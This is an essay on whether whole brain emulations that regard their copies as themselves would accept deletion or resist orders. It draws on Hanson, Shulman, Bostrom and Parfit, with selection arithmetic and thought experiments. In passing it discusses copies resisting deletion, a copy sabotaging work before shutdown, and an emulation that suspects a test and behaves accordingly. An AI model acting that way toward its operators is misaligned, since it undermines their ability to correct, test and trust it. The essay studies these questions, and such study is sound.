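# Would brain emulations that see their copies as themselves resist orders or accept sacrifice?

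## Emulations, copies and the claims to be tested

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. The idea interests economists and philosophers as well as neuroscientists because an emulation would be a computer file, and whoever controlled the computer could copy, pause, store or delete it. A firm that needed a hundred engineers for an afternoon could copy one engineer a hundred times and delete the copies in the evening.

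Two writers have said that many copies would accept being sacrificed. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects emulations to regard the deletion of a copy as much milder than death. Carl Shulman, who wrote on the subject as a visiting fellow at a research institute concerned with advanced AI, argues that related copies would form groups and sacrifice themselves for them as readily as ants do for a colony. If they are right, emulations might be very hard to frighten and very convenient for their owners.

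### What counts as an emulation, and how far off one is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) separates emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain it models, while an emulation also runs the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It would write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for deletion and coercion. Few diaries record how the author reacts to the threat of being erased, so a simulation would have little to draw on, whereas a faithful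 emulation would react as the person would. Shulman sets aside whether emulations would be conscious, since his predictions concern only what they would do.

The technology is a long way from meeting this standard for humans. Complete wiring maps of a nervous system, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest complete map so far, of a male fruit fly's 166,700 neurons. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.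 Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the fly map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that modelling these neurons "remains out of reach".

A wiring map also leaves a lot out. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a female fly's map into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons and gave it a simulated body but no training. It steered to 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18% when the wiring was shuffled. That is striking for wiring alone, but some known pathways failed because the model lacked things such as electrical synapses and the brain's ongoing background activity. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company Eon Systems' account of its own virtual insect, lists learning, hormonal change and internal state among the things largely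 missing, and fear and loyalty in a person presumably depend on these. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), responding to a wave of online fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies".

Projects at human scale are further from emulation than one might expect from their size. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion model neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They derived the connections from magnetic resonance scans, which cannot show single synapses, so the model matches a human brain in size but does not contain any person's memories. A "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 will learn from about 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).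 In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it would be a simulation, and it would not represent any particular person.

### One lawyer, copied ten times

Suppose the technology exists and a lawyer agrees to a scan. Mapping a brain at this resolution means slicing it up, so the biological lawyer dies and only the emulation remains. A law firm runs her on its computers. The firm is the *operator*, meaning whoever controls the computers an emulation runs on and so can copy, pause or delete it.

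At eight on Monday morning, when the lawyer is rested, the firm stores a snapshot of her, a *saved state* from which it can start her again at any time. It then makes ten copies, who wake with all her memories, including the memory of agreeing to this. Each gets one contract to review. These are *short-lived copies* (Hanson calls them "spurs"), which the firm makes for a single task and deletes when the task ends. The lawyer they split from is the *continuing copy*, and she spends the day with clients. At six the ten hand in their notes, and the firm deletes the copies. The continuing copy reads the notes that evening, with no memory of having written them.

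Hanson, who describes this world in *The Age of Em* (2016), estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever the worker would have learned from the task would be lost. He expects them to do most work, often in tasks of about an hour. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a more ruthless arrangement. The firm finds the hour at which the lawyer works best, saves her state from that hour, and starts a fresh copy of it for every short job. If a case file takes a week to read, one copy reads it, the firm saves her at that point, and all further copies start from there. The firm need not keep any copy running from one job to the next. It could start the lawyer saved at eight o'clock on Monday every day for a year, and each copy would begin as if it were that same Monday.

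How much a deletion destroys depends on when the operator last saved a copy. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to archive a copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. The seventh copy's Monday could then be kept in storage, though perhaps nobody would ever run it again. Without such archives, she loses ten hours of experience.

By noon the copies have begun to differ. The fourth has found signs that the client is cheating its pensioners, while the seventh has made friends with a paralegal. This difference in memory, values and loyalties is called *divergence*, and after ten hours it is slight. But suppose that six years ago a rival firm bought a licence to run the lawyer from an older saved state, and that this copy has since remarried and changed her religion. She too belongs to the *copy clan*, all the copies descended from one scanned person. Would the seventh copy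 see this one as herself? Hanson admits it is unclear whether identity would fade gradually or in jumps as copies diverge. Shulman suggests that members of a close group could agree to early deletion so that their values have no time to drift.

The timing of the question matters as much as the distance between the copies. At five to eight, before the split, the lawyer can expect eleven Mondays and, even after losing ten copies by evening, a Tuesday. At five to six, the seventh copy can expect no Tuesday, because the copy that continues shares her past but is not what she will become. Shulman calls such copies "copy-siblings", as distinct from the "copy-descendants" who come after one, and allows that someone might care about her descendants but not her siblings. The lawyer might therefore readily agree to the arrangement in the morning and see it differently by evening.

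### The two claims, and the question they raise

Hanson claims that emulations would see the deletion of a copy after a short task as a part of their own life that they choose not to remember. Shulman compares it to waking after a night of drinking with no memory of the party. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that this need not be true of every emulation, since some will think this way and those will volunteer for such work. The strong version of the claim is that an emulation of an ordinary person would come to accept deletion. The weak version is that only a few would, and that employers would copy those few by the million. Hanson's scenario requires only the weak version, since he expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages.

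The other claim is about loyalty. Shulman defines a *superorganism* as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and he argues that competition would favour such groups over emulations who each look after themselves. Hanson's clans are less extreme. Their members trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, and they share finances, legal liability and politics. Yet he also expects most emulations, secure in their clan, to put their energy into identifying with their job and their team, so the seventh copy could come to identify with the firm.

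Suppose that at two o'clock the firm orders the fourth copy to do something plainly wrong: backdate a document so that the client can keep the pensioners' money. She objects, and the firm threatens to delete her. If she regards the continuing copy as herself, she would see deletion as losing only a few hours, and she may well refuse. But the same attitude gives the firm other ways to get the document backdated. It can delete her without protest from the other copies, restart the lawyer as she was at eight o'clock and word the request more cleverly. Or it can threaten the continuing copy, whom she would mind losing as she would mind losing her own life. It is therefore unclear whether seeing her copies as herself would help her to refuse or help the firm to control her.

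Shulman's examples leave the answer open. He imagines a government that staffs its army and police with copies of one carefully tested saved state and replaces them before their values can change. He writes that such a force could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarianism. A willingness to be deleted can serve good or bad ends, and a copy who readily gives up her life may or may not readily disobey orders.

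### Four attitudes that look alike at six o'clock

The claim that an emulation sees its copies as itself can mean several things. Shulman says his argument doesn't depend on why copies are willing to accept sacrifice, because many combinations of values and beliefs would produce the same behaviour. He is right when it comes to forecasting how much work a firm gets out of its copies, but the reason matters a good deal for forecasting what a particular copy will do at a particular time.

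An emulation may believe that the copy that continues literally is her, just as she believes she will be the person who wakes in her bed tomorrow. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief could be true. If she holds it, she still fears for herself, but that fear now extends to all her copies. She no longer fears the deletion of one copy while others run, but she fears the deletion of all of them as much as she ever feared death, and she might dread the torture of any one of them as she would her own.

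Or she may doubt that the continuing copy is her but still care about its life as she would about her own future, because it has her memories and will finish what she began. This care could be nearly complete towards a sibling who split off this morning and weak towards the remarried lawyer at the rival firm. *Identification with copies* means treating the survival and interests of one's copies as one's own, wholly or in part. It includes both this care and the belief that a copy is literally oneself.

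Loyalty to the clan as a group requires neither. Shulman's example is a soldier who would give her life for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times provided that other copies took up her projects and commitments. She does not think that she is her country. Her readiness to die depends on the group's aims, so it matters a great deal who sets them. A copy with this kind of loyalty might defy the firm for the clan's sake, but she might also backdate the document if the clan asked her to.

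Last, she may have agreed at five to eight that the firm could replace her at six. Perhaps she did it for the money, or because the firm runs only those who agree, or because she thinks, like a consequentialist Shulman mentions, that one emulation should make way for another who will do more good. Her agreement doesn't settle how she will feel at six. Shulman expects emulations who care mainly about themselves to prefer escape, and an operator would have to enforce the agreement against them. The agreement also covers only her replacement, so she could still refuse an order to forge something at two without breaking it.

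A copy can hold several of these attitudes at once. She may believe that the continuing copy is her, be loyal to the clan and have agreed to be replaced. Shulman expects the best candidates for emulation to combine productivity with some mixture of views about identity and values. None of the four attitudes includes a view about the pensioners. If the fourth copy refuses, she acts on the conscience that the lawyer had before the scan, or on one that she has formed since. Her attitude to her copies affects what she loses by refusing and whom the firm can usefully threaten.

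### What can serve as evidence

There are no emulations to observe, so each kind of evidence can answer only part of the question. Economic and evolutionary theory can show which emulations would multiply if markets were as competitive as Hanson assumes, but not whether a human mind can hold the attitude those markets would reward. Thought experiments about personal identity bear on whether a copy who calmly accepts deletion is making a mistake, but people do not always live by their philosophy, and a copy could be right about survival and still be terrified. If we know what an emulation cares about, the logic of threats can show which threats ought to sway it and when it would benefit from a settled policy of refusal.

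Evidence about actual behaviour comes from people and animals that resemble emulations in one respect and differ in others. Surveys and experiments on duplicates record the reactions of living people, the same people who would be scanned, but none of them has ever met a copy. Identical twins and clonal animals live alongside their genetic doubles but have never shared a memory of last Sunday, as the lawyer's copies do. Psychologists have also studied *identity fusion*, a felt oneness with a group in which the personal self stays strong. They have some evidence about when people who feel it make sacrifices and when they dissent, but the groups are usually nations, families or bands of comrades.

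AI systems are the one case in which operators already run the same software as many copies and shut the copies down when a task ends. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk at Oxford, Shulman (2010) applied his argument to any intelligent software that could replace human workers and be copied cheaply, not only to brain emulations. But AI systems had no childhood and did not evolve a fear of death, so how they treat their copies may owe more to their training than to anything an emulated person would feel.

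## Economic and evolutionary arguments that copies would accept deletion

Emulations might come to take deletion calmly even if 99 people in 100 would never let a firm copy them in the morning and delete the copies at night. The firm could copy the hundredth person without limit. Hanson (1994) made this argument in *If Uploads Come First*, more than twenty years before *The Age of Em*. No one would have to change their mind, because emulations who already felt calm about deletion would multiply, while the others would struggle to find work.

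### Hanson's argument from wages

A human lawyer can take thirty years to raise and train, but a copy of an emulated lawyer needs only hardware to run on and can start work at once.

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, who would have to start life without her spouse or possessions. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages will cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own hardware. As long as the wage stays above her minimum, she and each of her copies can agree to be copied again. The wage for contract lawyers then falls to about the lowest that any such lawyer will accept, and copies of her make up a large share of the profession.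 Colleagues who find the idea repellent don't slow this down, because a few willing emulations are enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high.

Wages would stop falling if capable emulations refused to make more copies at such low pay, or if the pay no longer covered the hardware. Hanson grants that refusal would stop the fall early if values stayed as they are, because few productive people today would work for bare subsistence. But copying spreads the willingness to work for low pay, because the emulations who will work for least make the most copies, and a copy inherits its parent's outlook far more reliably than a child does. Investors would speed this up, because lenders want their money back and so would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values".

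Hanson applies the same reasoning to death. To put figures on his example, suppose a business venture costs as much as one copy, fails nine times in ten, and pays for twenty copies when it succeeds. When it fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. An emulation who sees this as a nine-in-ten chance of dying will decline. A clan whose members see it as losing some memories can stake a thousand copies and expect to end up with enough money for about two thousand. Hanson expects selection to favour emulations who are willing to lose copies when it is profitable. He doesn't expect it to favour recklessness, since emulations who copied themselves just because they liked the company would become numerous for a while and then lose out to those who invested more carefully.

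In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of running an emulation once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to the software. If only one person in ten thousand were both highly able and calm about deletion, a world of eight billion people would contain 800,000 such people, so a thousand should not be hard to find.

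In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes the sort of worker this process might produce. A short-lived copy wakes up rested, remembering years of training followed by a holiday and a rousing speech. He is eager to start and not much troubled that he will die at the end of the day. Emulations who worried about death would get less done, so employers would not have picked them. Besides avoiding time lost to sleep, employers might delete copies because demand fell, a better-trained version became available, or they feared that workers who ran for too long would plot against them. Bostrom mentions identification with the clan as a possible reason for being calm about death, but only for some emulations.

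Hanson is right to be cautious about how emulations would see their copies, because a market can reward only what a copy does. Worker bees, for example, die for the hive without any view about personal survival. So even if Hanson is right that the most common emulations would accept deletion, they need not see their copies as themselves.

### How fast a rare attitude could spread

Suppose that 1% of emulations accept deletion, and that in each round of copying their number grows 20% more than the number of the others. After *n* rounds, the ratio of accepting emulations to the rest is

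(1/99) × 1.2ⁿ

and the accepting emulations become the majority once 1.2ⁿ exceeds 99. For a long time little seems to happen. They make up 6% of the population after 10 rounds and 28% after 20. At round 25 they are just short of half, at round 26 they have 54%, and by round 51 they have 99%.

Starting from almost nothing delays this surprisingly little. Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds about 13 rounds, so a lineage that began as one emulation in a million would pass half after 76. This is why Hanson can make do with a few founders. The size of the advantage matters much more, as the same sum shows for a lineage that starts at 1%:

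| Extra growth per round | Rounds until the lineage passes half |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 20% | 26 |
| 5% | 95 |
| 2% | 233 |
| None | Never (it stays at 1%) |

The length of these rounds is hard to estimate. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double in less than a month, and the whole era to last a year or two in calendar time. If a round takes two weeks, 26 rounds would take a year, but 233 would take nine years, much longer than the era itself. But copying is quick, and a clan that can outbid others for existing hardware doesn't have to wait for new machines, so rounds might last days or hours.

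The calculation also assumes that every copy keeps its parent's attitude. Suppose that in each round 10% of the accepting emulations come to dread deletion, perhaps because they have made friends or had time to think. The accepting group still grows 8% faster than the others at first (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), but the emulations that change their minds add to the other group. The accepting share levels off at 40%, because at that point the whole population is growing by the same 8% (0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.08). If more than one in six change their minds each round, the accepting group dies out. A fairly modest rate of defection is therefore enough to keep the accepting emulations in a minority.

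A law could remove the advantage of accepting deletion by requiring employers to keep every copy running, whether or not it minded being deleted. The accepting 1% would then remain 1%. Bostrom points out that if the law instead forbids an employer to delete a copy without its consent, firms that employ unwilling emulations must pay for their upkeep indefinitely, while firms with willing ones need not. This rule would protect individual copies, but it would also give consenting lineages a larger advantage than they would have if employers could delete any copy, willing or not.

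A restriction would also have to hold nearly everywhere. If a tenth of the world's emulations lived in a country that allowed the practice, and their number grew 20% more per round than the number elsewhere, that country would have more than half of them after 13 rounds. Shulman makes this argument without figures. He expects other nations either to give up their rules to avoid falling behind or to come under the leader's influence, possibly by force. He thinks only a global authority that could restrain competition would prevent this. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could prevent it, but thinks the surveillance required would be hard to manage.

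### Shulman's case for superorganisms

In Hanson's account, emulations treat the loss of a copy as a minor matter. Shulman argues that they would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and he lists more ways a clan of copies would benefit from this than Hanson does.

Shulman thinks reusing the lawyer's best hour might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, since people lose so much working time to fatigue, boredom and sleep. Better training could raise output more, because a clan can make the first gain only once but could keep improving its training. It could teach the same skill to a thousand copies, each in a different way, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the other 999. If each generation did 5% better than the last, output would double in about 14 generations. The clan could also try out changes to the emulation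 software that imitate drugs, surgery or different genes. Shulman expects most of these to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the clan would have to be able to delete those copies and reuse the hardware. Some discoveries would work only on the clan's own members, and these would widen its lead over clans that refused to experiment.

A copy would have to accept far more in such experiments than in a day of contract review. At 7:55 the lawyer would have to accept a good chance of waking up deranged, which she could dread even if she thought of deletion as losing an afternoon.

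Repeated testing would also show a clan which members it could trust. An operator can put copies of one saved state through staged temptations until it knows how that state behaves. Bostrom adds that confidence falls as a copy lives on past the tested state, and that a clever emulation may suspect a test and behave accordingly. Deleting copies early, which Shulman proposes as a remedy for drifting values, would help with the first problem. Reliable values would also help a clan earn back heavy spending on training, which it can do only if its members don't make so many copies of themselves that wages collapse. Members who share the clan's aims would limit their copying without a court forcing them to.

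Shulman's most dramatic example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Emulations who care only about themselves would regard a 90% chance of death as a disaster. A superorganism would rebuild its lost members on hardware bought with the spoils, and he argues that the loss would be no worse to it than everyday deletion and replacement.

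The war example depends less on loyalty than it seems to. In Bostrom's version, a threat to kill nine-tenths of a population is a poor deterrent if the dead can be restarted from backups. Hanson made a similar point in 1994 about soldiers with recent backups, whose commanders would lose only hardware. A completely selfish emulation could accept such a war if she expected to wake from her own backup. Loyalty makes the difference only when the weapons also destroy the backups, or when the victors have room to restart only some of the dead.

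Shulman's argument applies to patriots and consequentialists as well as to people who think they survive in their copies, so many kinds of people could be founders. The existence of such founders is the safest premise in the argument.

He also describes a way for loyalty to grow out of ordinary self-interest. Call the original emulation A. She cares about whoever she will become, and she is about to split into B and C. Before the split she has no reason to prefer one to the other. Now suppose that B will later have a chance to give up something worth 10 to her so that C gains 30. A would want B to do it, since her two futures together come out 20 ahead, but a selfish B would refuse. So A has a reason, while she is still one person, to make B and C care about each other as much as about themselves. Shulman suggests that she could do so with the training methods that the clan has already developed.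 (Biologists get a comparable result for genes from Hamilton's rule, the condition under which helping a relative spreads one's own genes.)

If A cares equally about both, the reasoning works for her, but it only makes her want loyal descendants. She still needs a way to make them loyal that works on a human mind, and if its effect wears off within hours, a selfish B has no reason of her own to renew it. Lasting loyalty could matter a great deal in a scheme described in Slate Star Codex, where thousands of copies pool their retirement savings. When they stop work, one copy picked at random retires rich and the rest disappear. A might find this plan attractive, but B has to accept deletion after losing the draw.

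### Hanson's reply

In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that Shulman underrates how hard it is to keep values the same. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that can be put into every member of a superorganism with little effort. Hanson doubts that anyone could separate the values of a large mind so neatly from the rest of it. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart as well, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He points out that values match more closely within one brain than within a family or a species, and more closely within a firm than within a nation. Even creatures who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

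Constant resetting would also slow innovation. If one central emulation allows only brief copies of herself, it becomes hard to build up specialist skills, because there may be no easy way to merge what an accountant copy and a litigator copy have learned into a single mind. The version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson is also wary of breeding for extra loyalty. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, and he expects that pushing further would weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

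Bostrom partly answers the point about specialists. A clan could branch, training one copy for years as an accountant and another as an electrical engineer, and then make short-lived copies of each. It could also keep some members learning permanently and use the best of them as templates. This would give the clan varied skills, though not varied talents. But the long-lived members it needs for learning would have years to diverge, and Shulman's early deletions would not protect their values.

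Hanson would rely on property, contracts and trade for most of the gains that Shulman wants from loyalty. Before a copy is made, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers lived for a long time under a similar arrangement, since those who could not get enough food from their land starved. Hanson expects some selection for emulations who accept such deals peacefully, but probably much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism. A clan would already need property rights to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving its members, and enforcing them inside the clan as well would add little expense. Hanson grants that workers copied from the same intensely trained emulation would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason for this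 to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

Hanson has the better case on scale. Shulman shows that a clan would profit from loyalty, but larger and older clans have to spend more on keeping their members alike, and he doesn't estimate that cost. The two hardly disagree about deletion itself. Both expect most copies to accept deletion at six o'clock, Shulman because the copies put the clan first and Hanson because of a deal made before the copies existed.

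The two accounts differ over a copy who changes her mind shortly before her deletion. By definition, a loyal member would not do so, or not for long. Under Hanson's contracts, someone has to hold her to the deal, and the comparison with farmers offers little reassurance, since hungry farmers have often rebelled. If she is reviewing one contract on a locked-down machine, enforcement is easy because the firm can switch her off. It is harder if she knows the client's secrets or can spend her last hour spoiling the brief she is meant to finish. The value of willing workers thus depends on how much damage an unwilling one could do, and it would be highest in the jobs that require the most trust.

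### Where the argument is weakest

Copying somebody doesn't by itself give the copies a common goal. In Bostrom's example, a selfish man called Bob has a copy who is just as selfish, so each cares about himself and not the other. This causes trouble for the selection argument too. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that it would be easy to find people who would consent to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy. The obvious candidates were egoists who don't identify with their copies. Such a person would readily agree beforehand, but each copy is also an egoist, and it is the copy who faces deletion. Employers who selected people for their willingness to make short-lived copies could therefore end up with a workforce that hated being short-lived copies. They would have to select on how copies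 behave in the last hour before deletion, which they could do by observing thousands of those hours and reusing only the saved states whose copies had stayed calm.

Many human minds might not pass. A different participant in *Superintelligence 18* objected that an unaltered emulation keeps all the evolved traits of a human brain, including strong defences against sacrificing oneself for nothing. People do help their relatives, give generously in public and do favours for those who may return them, but pure altruism is rare. This objection weakens another of Bostrom's suggestions, that investors could select workers who hand any surplus pay back to their owners. It is a weaker objection to sacrifice for a clan, because clan members are closer to one another than any relatives are. It also describes typical people, while Hanson's argument needs only exceptional ones. But those exceptional people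 would have to stay calm when they really faced their own deletion, and we can't determine from economic theory whether they would.

Neither writer says enough about the size of the advantage. If short-lived copies halve a clan's costs, and the clan puts the whole saving into more copies, it grows twice as fast as its rivals and takes over in seven rounds. That calculation compares a willing copy with a worker who has to rest and sleep. It should instead use the cheapest arrangement that a copy who dreads deletion would accept, and on Hanson's figures some of these are very cheap. He estimates that the cost of running an emulation falls roughly in proportion to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed. So instead of deleting the lawyer's ten copies each evening, the firm could retire them and run them slowly. After a year it would have 3,650 retired lawyers. At a thousandth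 of human speed, they would need as much hardware as three or four people at full speed, a little over a third of what the ten working copies use. At a millionth, they would need a thousandth of that. Or the firm could store each copy's final state and promise to run it again one day.

Hanson notes that a slow retiree lives only as long as the civilisation around her stays stable, and a promise to restart a stored copy might be worth very little. Yet a copy who will accept storage costs her employer hardly more than one who will accept erasure, so the erasable copy's advantage could be nearer 2% than 20%. Competition would then favour emulations who stop work without resisting, but it would put much less pressure on them not to care whether they ever wake again.

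These arguments assume a period in which emulated people are the cheapest skilled workers. Hanson's 1994 essay supposes that artificial intelligence turns out to be very hard, and *The Age of Em* assumes that it will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That assumption now looks doubtful, because AI systems already do a good deal of skilled programming and mathematics, while the largest brain with a complete wiring map is still a fly's. Bostrom expected the emulation era to be brief anyway, because emulations would help to build something better. Without a large market for emulated labour, the few people who are calm about deletion would not be copied in large numbers, and operators would have to work with whatever attitudes their particular emulations happened to have.

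A market that selected emulations for accepting deletion would also select for other traits. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, who serve their employers without complaint. Some employers would want emulations that refuse improper orders. A clan of lawyers, for example, depends on its reputation, and all its members could lose their clients if one committed forgery. But an employer that wants obedience, and has a hundred candidates who all accept deletion calmly, would copy the one who follows orders. Most working emulations would then be both calm about deletion and obedient, even if neither trait tended to produce the other in the people first scanned.

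## Thought experiments about whether a deleted copy dies

A copy who accepts deletion calmly may be right that she has little to lose, or she may be about to die without realising it. Competition between firms would reward her calm either way. Philosophers have long argued about a very similar case, in which a man will soon die and knows that an exact replica of him will live on.

### Parfit's traveller

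In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by machine. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body in the process. A second machine on Mars receives the recording by radio and builds a replica from new matter, down to the cut he got shaving that morning. He travels this way for years. Then a new scanner records him without destroying his body but damages his heart, and he learns that he has only days to live. Over an intercom, the replica promises to care for his wife and children and to finish his book. The traveller recently tried to comfort a dying friend with similar thoughts, and he now finds little comfort in them. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case because the man on Earth is on a short side-branch while his life continues along the main line on Mars.

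A short-lived copy would be in much the same position as Parfit's traveller. She too would remember a whole life, and would know that she is about to end and that someone with the same memories will carry on. Parfit argues that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though he expects most people to think it nearly as bad as ordinary death.

Parfit begins with two psychological relations between a person and her past self. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering something she did, carrying out an intention she formed, or still wanting what she wanted before. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the links over a day number at least half of those that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may have few direct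 links to herself at twenty, but she is continuous with that younger self through the days between. Parfit uses "relation R" for connectedness, continuity or both, whatever causes them.

Now suppose that surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies, and that both halves work. Relation R holds between him and each of the resulting people. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing singles out one. Parfit concludes that the best description is that he is neither. But if only one transplant had worked, the man would have survived as that person, and the success of the other transplant takes nothing away from this one. Parfit writes the point as a formula:

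PI = R + U

For Parfit, personal identity is relation R plus uniqueness, which means that R holds to only one future person. Uniqueness depends on whether somebody else exists, perhaps in the next room, and Parfit argues that this can't make much difference to how good the man's relation to the future person is. He concludes that most of what matters must lie in R, and that treating division as death would "confuse two with zero".

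The argument fails if there is some further fact, such as a soul that goes to only one of the two resulting people. Parfit thinks the evidence is against souls. Without them, the question "Which one will be me?" is empty, like the question of which of two new parties was really the French Socialist Party after it split in 1881. Someone who knew everything that happened would have nothing left to find out. A copy who believes in souls has no reason to accept this conclusion.

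In the Branch-Line Case, the replica is continuous with the traveller as he was that morning, not as he is now. Parfit thinks so brief an overlap makes little difference. If the replica had split off forty years earlier and lived his own life since, their relation would be better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival".

Parfit defends his view that the cause of relation R doesn't matter by comparing the relation to sight. If artificial eyes gave someone the same visual experiences as natural ones, she would have something just as good as seeing. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contain two objections. The first is that causes sometimes matter a great deal, as when we wonder whether a friend said something kind out of love or to spare our feelings, and Parfit gives no argument for choosing sight as the comparison. The second is that the man on Earth seems right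 to worry more about his own imminent death than he would about his replica's. The second objection applies fully to emulations, but the first has less force because the continuing copy is software just as the short-lived ones are, and none of them has the normal cause of a human life.

### Is a deletion like a forgotten party?

Hanson's essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?* compares deleting a copy to forgetting a party, as Shulman does. Few people think a guest who drinks too much to remember the evening dies when it ends, and the copy's loss looks much the same. Hanson expects most emulations to have lived for at least fifty subjective years, so losing eight hours would mean losing less than a fifty-thousandth of that time.

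Parfit gives a similar example from his own life. He used to take a sleeping pill that left him awake for an hour and erased his memory of the second half. During that half-hour he was on a branch line, because the man who woke the next day would be continuous with him only as he was before it began. If he solved a problem in that time, he had to write himself a letter, since he would not remember an intention. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it. A short-lived copy likewise passes on what it has worked out through the notes it hands in at the end of the day.

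The comparison is right about how much experience is lost. But it may hide a difference, which we can see by changing the party one detail at a time until it becomes a deletion.

A guest who forgets what she said at an ordinary party still wakes with a headache, a bruise and perhaps a liking for somebody whose name she can't place. Suppose a machine removes those traces too, by resetting her brain at midnight to its exact state at eight o'clock. Nothing she thought or felt at the party then affects the woman who wakes the next morning. Next, suppose the machine instead discards her brain at midnight and starts a new one in the eight o'clock state. Finally, suppose it starts the new brain at eight, and the woman with that brain spends a quiet evening at home across town. At midnight, when the machine discards her brain, the guest at the party is in the position of a short-lived copy.

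Anyone who is relaxed about the first of these evenings and alarmed by the last has to decide which one first involves a death. Parfit would say that none of them does. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain would object when the machine throws the brain away, and someone who thinks each branch is a separate person would object once there are two women having two evenings. Hanson's comparison is comforting largely because the person who forgets an ordinary party is also the person who wakes up after it. The dancer can go to bed expecting a headache, but the copy has nothing to expect, and nobody will remember her afternoon as their own.

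Parfit knows that the sleeping pill case doesn't fully match the Branch-Line Case, because it has no second person awake at the same time. He covers that feature with another imaginary case, in which he divides his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam and each half works without knowing what the other is thinking. But the halves then reunite. Neither case involves one stream of experience stopping for good while another goes on, which is what people fear about deletion. Parfit thinks the two analogies are enough together. They may be, but only if combining the two features introduces nothing new.

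### Nine copies that end at five

Suppose an emulated translator splits into ten copies at nine in the morning. One copy carries on with her life and can expect another forty years. The other nine each translate a chapter and are deleted at five. The publisher pays £300 a chapter, and the £2,700 goes to the copy who continues.

A minute before the split, the translator might think of it as a lottery. If she believes she has a soul that will enter one of the ten at random, she has a nine-in-ten chance of ending at five, and her expected future shrinks from forty years to about four. Hardly anyone would accept that for £2,700. On Parfit's view there is no lottery, because nothing travels to one copy rather than another, and Relation R will hold between her and all ten. She keeps the forty years she would have had anyway, and the nine copies add 72 hours of work that nobody will remember, so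 the offer is good if she doesn't mind a dull day of work.

At five past nine, one of the ten reads on her screen that she is copy six and will end at five. By her own earlier reasoning nothing has gone wrong, since she knew that nine of the ten would read such a message. But the future looks different to her now. Parfit admits that his view is hardest to believe at this point. Before he presses the button, the traveller can look forward to forty years of life on Mars. Once the replica exists, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of division and then forward through the replica's life. Parfit grants that this would be difficult but doesn't count it as evidence against his theory, because he would expect people to find it hard even if the theory were true.

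Parfit's definitions support Shulman's distinction between a copy's descendants and her siblings. Just before nine, the translator is psychologically continuous with the copy who will go home that evening. A few minutes later, copy six is not psychologically continuous with that copy, because the chain linking them would have to go back to the split and then forward again.

The fee gives her a practical reason to reconsider. Before the split, she expects to do nine dull days' work and spend the money, but afterwards copy six does the work and somebody else spends the money. Parfit anticipated this problem when he imagined a man torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting desire, who plans to divide so that one resulting person can attend to each. The one who gets the duty would feel just as torn as the man did, and would ask why he should be the one to do it. All nine of the translator's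 copies could ask the same thing, even though each remembers thinking the plan fair.

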